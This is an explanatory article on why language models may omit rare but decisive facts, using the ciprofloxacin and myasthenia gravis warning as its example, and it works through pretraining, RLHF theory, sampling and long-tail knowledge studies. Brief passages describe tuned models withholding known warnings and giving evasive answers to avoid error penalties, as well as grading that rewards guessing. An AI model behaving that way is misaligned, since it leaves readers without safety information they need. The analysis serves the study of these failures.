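# Rare but decisive evidence in language model answers

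## What makes rare evidence decisive, and where a model can lose it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of text, that writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. People ask such models about medicines, symptoms, contracts and much else, and the answer usually has to fit into a few paragraphs. Sometimes an uncommon fact should decide what the reader does. For example, a drug may be dangerous to a small group of patients, or one report may contradict twenty others and be right. Many facts like these seldom appear in writing, and since a model learns from what people write, there is reason to suspect that its answers give them too little weight. There are several possible reasons this could happen, and they need different tests.

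Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can interfere with the signal that passes from nerve to muscle, so it may worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease of the junction between the two. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the intravenous form, revised in March 2022, has a boxed warning that includes an instruction to avoid the drug in patients with a known history of the disease. The document also mentions reports of deaths and of patients who needed a ventilator. Ye, Murdock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Epidemiology of myasthenia gravis in the United States* that about 320 in every million US adults, or 1 in 3,100, have the disease. The warning is therefore irrelevant to nearly everyone who asks about ciprofloxacin, but for the few who have myasthenia gravis it may be the most important sentence in the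 answer.

The evidence does not support wording much stronger than "may worsen". The FDA added the boxed warning for fluoroquinolones, the family that includes ciprofloxacin, in February 2011, according to *Overview of Side-Effects of Antibacterial Fluoroquinolones*. Cleveland Clinic's *Myasthenia Gravis Exacerbation With Quinolone and Macrolide Antibiotics* explains that the warning rests on case reports and case series with somewhat mixed results. In *Frequency and Severity of Myasthenia Gravis Exacerbations*, Uysal, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed twenty years of the clinic's records and found flare-ups after 2.4% of ciprofloxacin courses and 1.3% of courses of amoxicillin, the comparison antibiotic. The difference was not statistically significant, and an infection alone can trigger a flare-up. *Myasthenia gravis and community-acquired pneumonia* cites a cohort that seems to conflict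 with this finding, in which patients received more hospital care after fluoroquinolones.

Myasthenia gravis is also not one of the label's two formal contraindications, situations where the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) use the same example in *LABEL*, a study of how drug facts reach language models, and write that ciprofloxacin "must not be given" to patients with the disease, which goes a little further than the FDA does.

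### When a rare fact is worth stating

Evidence is decision-critical when it would change the best action for the person asking, or raise the expected value of that action by more than the cost of reading it. (Expected value is an average over the possible results that weights each one by its probability.) Suppose that a warning applies to a share p of the people who ask a question, that each of them avoids an average loss of L units by reading it, and that reading it costs everyone c units of time and attention. The warning earns its place when

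p × L > c

Let L be 5,000 and c be 0.1. If the warning applies to 1 reader in 1,000, it is worth 5 units per reader, which is fifty times c. If it applies to only 1 in 100,000, it is worth 0.05 units per reader, which is half of c, so a good answer leaves it out. The warning's value equals c when it applies to 1 reader in 50,000.

The units are arbitrary, and two people could easily disagree about them by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the answer depends on who is asking. Among commercially or Medicare-insured Americans aged 65 and over, Ye and colleagues found myasthenia gravis in about 1 in 1,000, three times the rate for all adults. If someone mentions taking pyridostigmine, a drug that mainly treats myasthenia gravis, p rises to nearly 1. The warning is then worth close to 5,000 units and should come first in the answer.

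L must be estimated with the same care, since it is an average over people most of whom would come to no harm anyway. A rough calculation from the figures in Uysal and colleagues assumes that the gap of about one percentage point between ciprofloxacin and amoxicillin is real, and that amoxicillin would cure the infection equally well. L is then a hundredth of the loss from one flare-up. If 1 reader in 3,100 is affected and reading the warning counts as a loss of 0.1 units, the warning is worth including when the loss from a flare-up exceeds about 31,000 units. That is 310,000 times the loss from reading the sentence, or about eleven days if the sentence takes three seconds to read. Of the 17 flare-ups that followed ciprofloxacin and two other antibiotics in those records, six reached or approached a crisis, the stage at which patients need help to breathe. So the warning is probably worth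 including for an average adult, though by a smaller margin than its place in a box would suggest, and it may not be worth including if the gap is due to chance.

FDA reasons similarly, but without the arithmetic. Its *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) advises manufacturers to order warnings by clinical significance, which depends on how serious a reaction is, how far it can be prevented or mitigated, and how likely it is.

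So leaving out a rare fact is not always an error. It counts as an omission only if the person needed that fact. An extra warning also probably does more harm than its reading time alone suggests, because each warning makes the others easier to overlook. If a 1-in-100,000 warning makes readers 1% less likely to notice the 5-unit warning beside it, another 0.05 units are lost, which is all the rarer warning was worth. FDA (2006) made this point in the preamble to a rule on drug labels, saying that overwarning can harm patients just as underwarning can, and that warnings about theoretical hazards can make real ones seem less significant. The agency had a motive to stress that side, since it was arguing against state lawsuits over missing warnings, but the mechanism is still plausible.

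A language model test that only counts missing facts will mark down answers that were appropriately short. A fair test needs at least a rough p and L for every fact on its list.

### Three frequencies

In its 2011 guidance, the FDA discourages describing side effects as "rare", "infrequent" or "frequent" because these words have no precise meaning, and prefers ranges such as "less than 1/500". With language models, "rare" is also ambiguous because it can refer to three different counts.

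*Textual frequency* is how often a fact appears in a model's training text. A fact with low textual frequency is a *long-tail fact*. *Real-world frequency* is how often an event or condition occurs, regardless of how often people write about it. *Context frequency* is how many of the documents in the model's context contain a given claim.

How often something is written about can differ enormously from how often it happens. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in three large news outlets. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of New York Times coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of the deaths. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage. News is only one part of training text, and the proportions elsewhere will be different.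 Still, an event can be very rare without being a long-tail fact, and a model might well overstate some dramatic rare dangers while it neglects other rare ones.

Context frequency depends heavily on the search that fetched the documents. For each drug in their study, Rayeed and colleagues collected 40 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, using one query about therapeutic use for 20 of them and another about adverse effects and contraindications for the other 20. A model given those abstracts would have a great deal of information about harm in its context, whatever the balance of the wider literature. Without the harm query, the context might contain very little. Copies also distort the count. If twenty websites repeat one press release and a single report contradicts it, the context frequencies are 20 and 1, although there are only two independent sources.

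How rare the ciprofloxacin warning is depends on the measure. It applies to 1 adult in 3,100. It probably appears rarely in general reference prose, since *LABEL* found that such prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its limits. Its context frequency is zero until someone retrieves a document that contains it.

### How a model produces an answer

The first stage of building a language model is *pretraining*. The model goes through a large collection of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the word that actually came next more probable, usually by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. After "ciprofloxacin treats bacterial", for example, a trained model gives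 "infections" a very high probability. The model holds what it has learned about ciprofloxacin as a tendency to make some continuations more likely than others, not as a separate entry for each fact.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions helpfully. Developers therefore add *preference tuning*, further training that makes the model more likely to produce answers that people, or a learned reward model, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. Training usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the *reference model*, which is the model before preference tuning.

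The system then writes an answer by *sampling*. It draws the next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. If a model mentions myasthenia gravis in 3% of its answers about ciprofloxacin, a person who asks once will most likely not see it, although the model can produce it. Many systems also cut off improbable words before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to some total, say 90%. A word with a probability of 2% that falls outside that group cannot be drawn. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of how these systems handle rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that such cut-offs often remove the correct word for a long-tail fact.

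With *retrieval*, a search component searches for relevant documents and places what it finds in the context, the text available to the model when it answers. The model can then draw on these documents as well as on its parameters. It still generates the answer word by word through the same probabilities, so a warning in a retrieved document may not reach the reader.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

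Suppose someone asks a model about ciprofloxacin for a bladder infection, and the answer does not mention myasthenia gravis. We can't tell why from the answer alone. Badhe and colleagues sort such losses by the stage at which they arise, from pretraining to sampling. It may be more useful for choosing a remedy to ask what happened to the evidence, and there are four possibilities.

A model may miss a decisive fact because people rarely wrote it down, leaving little in the training text to learn from. Rewording the question cannot recover a fact the model never learned. To establish that this is the cause, a researcher has to count statements of the fact itself in the training text. For a drug warning, counting mentions of the drug's name is not enough because, as Rayeed and colleagues observe, a drug's benefits and dangers share that name, and a famous drug may have an obscure contraindication.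 Even a low count does not prove that the model lacks the fact, since it might infer the danger of ciprofloxacin from statements about fluoroquinolones in general. The remedy is to supply a source that states the fact. For drugs this is easy in principle, because the warning appears in capitals at the top of the official label, even if it may be scarce in ordinary prose.

The model may instead have learned the fact but fail to recall it, which a direct question can test. If a model correctly answers whether ciprofloxacin is safe for people with myasthenia gravis, but omits the risk when asked about the drug in general, it learned the fact but did not recall it for the general question. The tester should also ask about conditions that carry no such risk, because a model that calls every drug unsafe for everyone would otherwise pass the test. It may be enough to ask explicitly for contraindications,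 to sample several answers and compare them, or to have the system ask about existing illnesses before it recommends anything, so more training text may not be needed.

A model can also overlook available evidence when more common material outnumbers it. For example, if one of twenty retrieved documents contains a warning and the other nineteen describe doses and benefits, the summary may omit the warning. Similarly, a model working without documents may give a common fact in place of a rarer, related one. An experiment can isolate the effect of numbers by keeping the document with the warning fixed and varying how many others surround it. If the warning disappears from the answer as the others multiply, the cause is their frequency in the context, and adding more documents could make the problem worse. Better remedies would be to remove duplicates, give official sources more weight, or search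 each document separately for warnings before writing the answer.

Finally, a model may have a fact available and withhold it. Withholding here means that preference tuning has made answers without the fact more probable, and it need not imply intention. This may happen because raters liked brevity or reassurance, or because, as Badhe and colleagues suggest, a vague or evasive answer avoids the penalty for a mistake. Researchers can test for withholding by comparing the tuned model with its reference model on the same questions and with the same sampling settings. The remedy is to change what the tuning rewards or to add an instruction that overrides the tendency, and a better document collection would not address the cause.

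Direct questioning cannot distinguish withholding from failed recall, because in both cases the model answers the direct question correctly but otherwise omits the fact. Comparing the model with its reference model would distinguish them, but developers of commercial models seldom release the reference model. Even with both models, a drop in the number of warnings after tuning does not by itself show whether the answers improved. They improved if the lost warnings were of the 1-in-100,000 kind, but if they were of the 1-in-1,000 kind, each lost warning left each reader about 5 units worse off.

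## What theory predicts about frequency and preference tuning

Pretraining and preference tuning each optimise a definite quantity, so we can calculate what an ideal version of each would do to a rare fact. The effect depends more on whether the fact is part of the usual answer to the question than on how rare it is in the training text overall.

### Pretraining follows the frequency of text

Pretraining minimises the average of −log q(x) over the training text, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text x and log is the natural logarithm. This average loss weights each statement by how often it appears and takes no account of the harm a reader might suffer without it. If a sentence makes up a millionth of the text, raising its probability from 1% to 50% lowers the average loss by log 50, or 3.9, times a millionth. Raising the probability of a sentence that makes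 up a thousandth of the text from 50% to 51% lowers the loss about five times as much. If the model has too few parameters for both, training favours the tiny improvement to the common sentence.

However, the loss does not push a rare fact below its share of the text. With unlimited text and parameters, the average loss is lowest when q matches the text exactly. If 3% of passages about ciprofloxacin warned about myasthenia gravis, a perfect pretrained model would include the warning in 3% of its passages about the drug, so it would usually omit the warning from a general answer. It would probably include the warning if the question named the disease, because the answer would then follow the much smaller body of text that mentions both, where the warning is presumably common.

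### Errors and facts seen only once

Real training text is finite, and many facts never appear in it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calculates how many false statements this should cause. It starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Ada, three are about Ben, and Cleo, Dev and Eli have one each. We can estimate how likely the next statement is to be about somebody new by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for every statement about Ada or Ben, but not for the statements about Cleo, Dev and Eli. Three of the ten statements are therefore new relative to the rest, so the Good-Turing estimate is 30%. Dividing by the number of people instead of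 the number of statements would wrongly give 60%.

A model is calibrated, roughly in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the facts it states with probability z make up on average a share z of what people write. About 30% of future statements will concern people other than the five in the collection, so a calibrated model has to give about 30% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. Each of those people has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and nothing in the training text shows which is correct, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

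Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof treats the model as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds some threshold. Where such a judge cannot separate true statements from false ones, the model must make errors at about twice the judge's rate. For facts with no pattern behind them, this gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

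error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in the same example. The lower bound is weaker for small collections, falling to about 8% for a million statements.

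Pretraining tends to produce the calibration that the argument depends on. If a model gave a large group of statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss, and training would usually make that change.

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts the model never saw. A model can memorise a fact it saw once, so the result does not show that it will get Cleo's birthday wrong. The theorem also concerns false statements, whereas a missing drug warning is an omission. It covers only arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why pretraining should cause errors about facts that usually appear several times or facts that follow a rule. A danger shared by a whole family of antibiotics is less arbitrary, and copies of an official label may appear on many websites. The bound is therefore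 more relevant to an isolated case report than to a boxed warning.

The bound also requires that no unseen statement be much likelier than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that if we assume only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements. The stronger version also assumes that their expected frequencies are equal.

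The bound applies to a calibrated pretrained model, and later training can escape it. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Tuning that discourages uncertain statements could therefore reduce errors but also make the model leave out some true statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests create the opposite pressure, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, which makes guessing the best policy. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error, or nine points when t = 0.9, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. The theory does not establish which pressure is stronger for rare warnings.

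### What preference tuning aims for

Let y be a complete answer to some question, π₀(y) its probability under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the tuned model, and r(y) its reward. RLHF normally searches for the π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀), measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from the tuned model, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive number β is the price of moving. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible π is

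π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation is short. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the whole objective turns into

β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second part is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Without the KL penalty for departing from the reference model, the optimal model would always give the highest-reward answer.

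Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. An answer that was nine times as likely as another before tuning is still nine times as likely afterwards. So if raters are indifferent to a warning, this theory predicts that tuning will not change how often it appears. Tuning also never reduces an answer's probability to zero, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in a general form.

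But even a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly, since a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by 2.7 if β is 0.1 and by about 22,000 if β is 0.01. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes models towards a few answers. The KL penalty only counteracts this push, and developers have to choose its strength carefully.

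Raters may also prefer text because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this typicality bias as an extra term in the reward:

r(y) = u(y) + α × log π₀(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model learned from a vast amount of text, so its probability for an answer is a reasonable measure of how typical the answer is. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

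π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The bias raises the original probability to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. With α/β = 1, the power is 2 and the formula squares every probability. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to lowering the temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens a model's probabilities. They found a positive α in a set of human ratings, but they measured likelihood per token, so their estimate cannot go straight into a formula about whole answers.

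Now suppose there are only two possible answers about ciprofloxacin. They are the same except that one includes the warning about myasthenia gravis.

| Share with the warning before tuning | Typicality bias, α/β | Reward bonus for the warning | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | none | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | none | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 3β | 69% |
| 10% | 1 | 3β | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | none | 69% |

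If the warning starts at a 10% share, its odds are 1 to 9. Typicality bias squares the odds to 1 to 81, which lowers the share to 1.2%. A bonus of 3β alone multiplies the original odds by exp(3), about 20, which gives 20 to 9 and raises the share to 69%. With both effects, the odds are 20 to 81, or about 20%. If the warning starts at 60%, its odds are 3 to 2, and typicality bias squares them to 9 to 4, which raises the share to 69%.

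Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a reward gap of g means that raters choose the better answer in a share 1/(1 + exp(−g)) of comparisons. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 3β is 0.3, and raters need to choose the answer with the warning only 57% of the time. If β is 1, they need to choose it 95% of the time. With α/β = 1, the bonus needed to cancel the typicality bias and keep the warning at its starting frequency grows fairly slowly as the warning becomes rarer. It is 2.2β for a warning that starts at 10%, 4.6β for one that starts at 1%, and 6.9β for one that starts at 0.1%.

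Yet the warning may earn no bonus at all. The disease is so rare that the warning will apply to almost none of the raters, and some may regard it as clutter. Raters with medical training, or with instructions to reward important warnings, could produce a quite different reward.

### Rare answers and rare facts

The formula assigns probabilities to whole answers, so how often the warning appears in text matters only through the share of the reference model's answers that include it. This is why typicality bias lowers the share of answers with the warning from 10% to 1.2% in one row of the table and raises it from 60% to 69% in another. Mode-seeking makes a rare fact appear more reliably if the usual answer includes it, and tends to eliminate it otherwise.

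The distinction could matter a lot for drug information. If most drug leaflets follow a template with a section on who should avoid the drug, and a model has learned to answer in the same form, most of its answers could include a contraindication that writers seldom mention elsewhere. If the usual answer is instead a friendly paragraph about what the drug treats, preference tuning would reinforce the omission of the contraindication.

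The usual answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the reference model mentions the risk in 10% of general answers about ciprofloxacin and in 90% of answers to people who say they have myasthenia gravis, tuning with α/β = 1 and no bonus moves these shares to 1.2% and 98.8%. A test that included only questions mentioning the disease would show an improvement, but patients who didn't mention it because they didn't know it was relevant would almost never see the warning.

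Unlike in the two-answer example, a model can express the same warning in many ways, and the formula squares the probability of each complete wording separately. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers contain the warning, divided equally among six wordings, and the other 40% are one stock answer without it. Squaring gives 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the warning and 0.16 for the stock answer, so the warning's share falls to 27%. A fact that appears in most answers can therefore lose its majority if those answers vary and the alternative is always phrased the same way. In practice the answers without the warning would vary too, and the result depends on which group is more concentrated in a few wordings.

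A loss of variety is harmful when the reward does not distinguish between the answers or favours the wrong one. But if the reward strongly favours an answer that contains every warning worth reading, a model that always gives that answer is better for the reader than one that gives it half the time.

### Preference collapse

A warning can also stay rare when raters want it and have no bias towards familiar text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers and a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. When β is 1, the odds after tuning are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose raters choose the answer with the warning 70% of the time, but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time. The new odds are 1/99 × 70/30, so the warning appears in 2.3% of answers.

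Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, where the reference model's odds are so lopsided that some people's preferences have almost no effect on the tuned model. They are mostly concerned with minority opinions, but as the example shows, even a majority preference can have little effect. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the reference model's influence.

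They also looked at two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of answers, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may be one reason, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words and so generally shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. If a warning adds 20 words and each has a probability of 70%, that exact wording has a probability of only 0.08%. This probably overstates the risk of losing the warning, because many other wordings would serve equally well and their probabilities add up.

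To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. When they applied this method to every possible answer, OPT-1.3B produced largely unnatural text, so they restricted it to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. The restricted version reduced the mismatch with preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. A very rare warning might fall below the threshold and gain nothing. Matching preferences may also be the wrong goal here. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model could sensibly suggest coffee 70% of the time, but a warning that is worth the time it takes to read should appear every time the same person asks the same question.

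### Forward and reverse divergence

Researchers often explain the loss of rare answers by the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Forward KL averages over the target distribution, and reverse KL averages over the model's own answers. If the target includes a warning in 10% of answers, and the model never gives one but otherwise matches the target, the forward divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to answers that the target contains. The reverse divergence is only log(1/0.9), or 0.105. If the target includes the warning in 1% of answers, the reverse divergence falls to 0.01.

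Pretraining minimises a forward divergence from the training text to the model. Tuning minimises a reverse divergence from the model to π*, as the rewritten objective above shows. This is why pretraining is usually called mass-covering and tuning mode-seeking.

This explanation is incomplete, because both divergences are zero when the model reaches the target exactly. The direction of the divergence matters only if the model cannot represent the target or training stops early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the first case for tasks where every answer is either valid or invalid. If no setting of the parameters gives the ideal spread over valid answers, a small β favours models that concentrate on very few of them, even though the KL term is meant to preserve the reference model's variety.

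The target itself may be narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target. When the penalty is weak, the target tends to be concentrated under both forward and reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for the forward version, in which the penalty is β × KL(π₀‖π). If the best-rewarded answer starts at 10%, every other answer earns one unit less reward, and β is 0.05, then the other answers together keep at most 4.5%, down from 90%. Under the standard reverse penalty, the earlier formula leaves them about 2 in 100 million. Forward KL preserves far more of the other answers in this example, but it would still remove most warnings if the best-rewarded answer had none.

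Sources also disagree about what reverse KL does to existing knowledge. In experiments on mathematics and database queries in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The paper recommends a forward KL penalty, which works like rehearsal because it repeatedly trains the model on the reference model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an argument for the opposite prediction. It says that training a model with forward KL to cover a new target can pull probability away from what the model already knew, whereas reverse KL can shift one group of answers and leave the others untouched. Both mechanisms are plausible, and neither argument concerns drug warnings specifically.

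### How sampling removes what remains

The optimum gives even a very rare answer some probability, but truncated sampling can reduce it to zero. Suppose a single word decides whether the model adds the warning or ends the answer, and nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely options needed to reach a total probability of 95%. Before tuning, ending the answer has a probability of 90%, so sampling also keeps the word that begins the warning. If typicality bias raises the 90% to 98.8%, sampling keeps only the option of ending the answer, and the model can no longer give the warning at that point, however many times someone asks.

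Most experiments in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a nucleus threshold of 90% and a top-k limit of 50 words. A 90% threshold would remove the warning in this example even before tuning, while the top-k limit alone would keep it. Real answers usually have several places where a warning could be added, so a warning removed at one place may still appear at another. But a warning that is improbable at every place could disappear completely.

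### Testing the formula

The results about the optimum assume that the model is flexible enough to reach it and that training continues until it does. These assumptions may not hold in practice. In a simplified problem with several equally good actions, Dang and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept the good actions in their original proportions. Without the penalty, chance reinforced one of them early, and training then made it steadily more likely until it displaced the rest. Some developers omit the penalty and rely on stopping training early. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, most often a common one. Even the ideal outcome of this method can depart from the formula by widening the gap in probability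 between two equally correct answers.

For two groups of answers, with and without a warning, the theory does make a prediction that researchers could check:

log odds after tuning = (1 + α/β) × log odds before tuning + b/β

Here b is the reward bonus for the warning. Someone with access to both models could measure the odds for many warnings and plot them. If raters have no typicality bias and value all the warnings equally, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. A slope above 1 would mean tuning made common warnings more common and rare ones rarer.

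A steeper line would not prove that typicality bias was the cause. Training without a KL penalty, a lower temperature, or variation in wording could have a similar effect. Raters may also give larger bonuses to well-known warnings, which would steepen the line even if familiar phrasing had no influence on them. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how familiar a warning sounds while keeping its usefulness fixed. The formula also takes the odds before tuning as given, and those depend on what the model learned from its training text.

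## What studies of training text show about rarely written facts

If models omit warnings because people seldom wrote them down, the number of documents containing a fact should predict whether a model has learned it. Checking this requires the training text, which most developers keep private, so the early studies used open models. They tested these models on trivia questions and found a strong link between document counts and correct answers. More recent work suggests that the largest models have learned most of the rare facts in such tests but often fail to produce them when asked. Drug warnings may be harder for models than trivia, and the evidence on them comes mainly from small models.

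### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to identify people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

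Kandpal and colleagues' counts of relevant documents are noisy. When they read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. A question with ten such documents may therefore have only about three that answer it. The researchers also discarded questions with no relevant documents, because the counting program had probably made a mistake, so the results do not cover facts that are missing from the text altogether.

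Frequent mentions of an entity do not help a model answer questions about rarely written facts involving that entity. In general, accuracy also correlates with the number of training documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer's. But this correlation disappears among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on them, which suggests that the models' failures aren't simply due to rare questions being harder. To test whether the documents cause a model to know a fact, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after removing every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions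 that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents probably cause a model to know common facts. Accuracy barely changed on the rare questions, because the model trained on the full collection had already answered them badly. The experiment therefore shows little about how many documents a model needs to learn a rare fact.

Models' accuracy on rare questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their number of parameters. Extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has, although their introduction gives 10^15 as an example. More text of the same kind seemed unlikely to help much, because mostly the same facts were rare in five separate collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to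 0.97. Giving the models a passage that contained the answer helped far more, and they then did no worse on rare questions than on common ones.

### Facts that a model has learned but cannot recall

The forecast of 10^18 parameters now looks far too high. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95% to 98% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had learned 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages. Google does not publish the model's size, but 10^18 parameters at one byte each would fill a million one-terabyte drives, so the model must be far smaller than that. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and page visits are not a count of documents.

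Calderon and colleagues separate encoding, meaning that a model has stored a fact, from recall. In the encoding test, the model reads the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and either continues it or answers a question about what comes next. The model has probably seen the article in training, so the test resembles the conditions in which it learned the fact. The model passes if it is usually right on either task over eight attempts. In the recall test, it answers four questions without the surrounding text and must usually be right on all four. Two of these are reverse questions, which swap the item given and the item asked for. The study graded more than 4 million answers.

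By this standard, the leading models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited fifth of pages and 63.3% from the least visited fifth, a gap of 21 points, compared with 5 points for encoding. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded.

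The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each test for a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, with independent results across tests. It passes at least one of the two encoding tests for 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare facts, a gap of 1 point. It passes all four recall tests for 81% and 63%, a gap of about 19 points. Rare facts in this example are no harder to recall than to encode, so the scoring rules alone produce most of the pattern. Real test results are surely correlated, which makes the true effect of the rules smaller. The encoding test also seems to measure something real, since reasoning helped the model recall many more of the encoded facts than of the unencoded ones.

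Reverse questions could matter a lot for drug warnings. An article about ciprofloxacin usually mentions the drug first and the disease later, but a patient with myasthenia gravis who asks which antibiotics to avoid needs the model to recall the drug from the disease. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on ordinary questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones, so a multiple-choice test may miss the problem.

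Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures without reasoning peaked at 40%. Some rise in recall failures is inevitable as models store more, because only stored facts can count as recall failures. It is unclear why rare facts are harder to recall. Badhe and colleagues suggest that a model stores many facts in overlapping patterns, and that common facts interfere with rare ones.

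All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text. A contraindication that appears mainly in drug labels could be much less likely to enter a model's parameters.

### How text covers a drug's benefits and dangers

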